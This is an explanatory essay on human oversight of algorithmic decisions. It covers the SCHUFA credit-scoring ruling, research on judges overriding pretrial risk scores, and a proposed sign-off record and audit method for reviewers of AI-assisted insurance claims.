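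The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no way to find out why she was refused, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and banks generally don't have the information to do so.

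After the ruling, a company that sells scores can no longer assume that having a person at the end of the process relieves it of responsibility. A lender that wants to show that its staff really decide would need evidence such as how often they depart from low scores, and why. The ruling doesn't make every credit score illegal, and it left the German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring with sufficient safeguards. It also doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it concerns decisions about people, not choices such as which scanner to buy.

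### The case against relying on human oversight

Many governments require a person to review an algorithm's recommendations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already have such rules, though theirs are less specific than the EU's. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 of these policies and argued that they rely on abilities people don't have. People often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, even when they are required to correct it.

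Green thinks rules that require a person to review an algorithm's output can be worse than useless. A government may adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will review its output, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could review this case before the agency was allowed to use the algorithm.

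Defenders of human review can accept that people are poor at spotting errors and still want them involved. A person can hear an appeal, as the GDPR requires for some automated decisions, and can consider facts that the algorithm never received. For example, a benefits officer may learn that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. A person can also be required to give reasons and answer questions in court. These are good arguments for human review, but they only work if the reviewer has time to listen and the power to change the result. They also don't justify using an inaccurate algorithm.

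### How judges used risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime if released before trial. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider these scores and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason.

Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, 90 percent of defendants would have been released immediately without having to pay. Judges granted this to only 29 percent at the first bail decision, so they must have rejected at least 61 of every 90 recommendations for such release, or about two-thirds. The law did change how judges set bail, but they gradually returned to their old habits.

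Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Stevenson found no effect of the scores on racial gaps in detention after accounting for different trends across the state, so it is less clear whether the scores changed who stayed in jail.

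To find out whether overrides are accurate, researchers have to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) did this by relying on courts' almost random assignment of cases to stricter or more lenient judges. When overriding the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking details of a case.

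These results support Green's doubts about people's ability to correct algorithms. The judges overrode the algorithm often and usually badly, so their problem was not automation bias. Fear of blame may be one reason. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, newspapers may report it, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have caused no trouble. The results also support the argument for local knowledge, though only for a minority of judges. A court can't know which judges these are unless it tracks their overrides.

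Some overrides that make predictions worse may still be defensible. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that judges in Virginia were systematically lenient towards young defendants when sentencing, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. A risk score can't determine whether youth should reduce a sentence, so a judge who departs from the score for this reason is making a judgement call and should say so.

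### A sign-off record

A short record of each important decision can show what the responsible person actually did. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI to advise reviewers on storm damage claims. For one disputed claim, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| First judgement, before seeing the AI's advice | Pay. Fairly sure, because the photographs match the storm damage. |
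| The AI's advice | Refuse, because the roof was already damaged. The software saves the full output and the model's version. |
| Final decision and reason | Pay. The AI relied on an old photograph that shows the house next door. I checked the address. |
| Objections and replies | A junior colleague noticed that the repair bill had no date. The builder sent a dated copy. |
| Person responsible | The reviewer's name, the time spent and any information that was unavailable. |

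The software should lock the reviewer's first judgement before it displays the AI's advice. When the two differ, reviewers should have to give a reason for their decision, whether they follow the AI or depart from it. If only departures need a reason, following the AI becomes less work and easier to defend. The reason should name something the reviewer checked, not just restate the AI's argument.

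Reviewers also need to write the record as they make the decision. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions afterwards tended to remember seeing expected signs that were never there. An honest reviewer could likewise remember checking a photograph they never opened.

Keeping the record takes little time if routine cases need only a first judgement and a click. A reviewer who handles 1,000 claims a year, disagrees with the AI on 200 and writes for two minutes about each disagreement would spend less than seven hours a year writing.

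### How an auditor would read a year of records

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether human oversight is effective. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that every form is signed, but has to compare the entries to find out whether the reviewer made any difference.

Suppose an experienced assessor decides the 200 disputed claims again, without seeing the AI's advice or the reviewer's answers. Treating the assessor's decisions as correct gives these results:

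| What the reviewer did | Claims | AI was right | First judgement was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| Kept the first judgement | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The reviewer decided 105 + 30 = 135 of these claims correctly. Always following the AI would have given 125 correct decisions, and never following it would have given 75. The reviewer got ten more claims right than the AI, but also gave up 45 correct judgements. The auditor should read the reviewer's reasons for those 45 switches. If the reviewer mostly repeats the AI's argument, they probably accepted it without checking. If the reviewer cites sensible checks that happened to mislead, they may need better information instead of more warnings.

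The auditor should also check a random sample of the 800 claims on which the reviewer and the AI agreed. If four out of 80 are wrong, there are probably about 40 errors among the agreed claims over the year, and an audit of the disagreements alone would miss all of them. Where claims have more than one defensible answer, the auditor can't count errors this way, but can still check whether the reviewer considered the alternatives and how often the AI changed the reviewer's mind.

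Some patterns suggest that the record is unreliable. If a reviewer's first judgements suddenly begin to match the AI's almost every time, the reviewer may have found a way to see its advice early. A reviewer who gives the same sentence as the reason for 100 decisions probably hasn't explained any of them. If a year passes without an objection, it is more likely that people kept their doubts to themselves than that they had none. For each recorded objection, the auditor should check whether someone investigated it and, if it was correct, whether it changed the decision.

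Auditors should read the reasons before they learn how a case turned out, because a bad result makes a sensible decision look careless. They should also compare reviewers. If one reviewer switches to wrong answers far more often than colleagues with similar claims, that person may need training. If nearly all reviewers often switch to wrong answers, and their records show 90 seconds per claim, auditors should question the manager who set the time limit.
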